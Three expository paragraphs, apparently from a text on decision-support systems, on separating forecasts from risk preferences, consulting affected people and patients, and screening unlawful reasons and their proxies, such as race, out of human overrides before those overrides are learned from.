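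Managers at the retailer Fildes and Goodwin studied had never said how great a risk of running out of stock they would accept, so each forecaster made an informal guess and added it to the forecast. Other managers could then mistake the result for expected sales. Fildes and Goodwin recommend forecasting the most likely demand first, then adjusting for the relative costs of too much stock and too little.

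People affected by a policy also deserve a say, because officers can only describe applicants' interests second-hand. The office could consult local borrowers and debt advisers before its board decides about payday lending. In medicine, the choice often belongs to the individual patient. If a doctor overrides a recommendation because the patient would rather live with some pain than feel drowsy, the hospital should have the system ask for each patient's preference before it recommends anything, rather than teach it that the drug is worse.

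Some reasons are unacceptable even if they predict the outcome. A bank that found a link between race and repayment in its officers' overrides would learn something about its town or its officers, but could not lawfully use race to decide who gets a loan. Someone has to screen out unacceptable reasons before the rest are tested for accuracy, and also look for proxies for them, such as a neighbourhood that officers mention mainly when the applicant belongs to a particular group.
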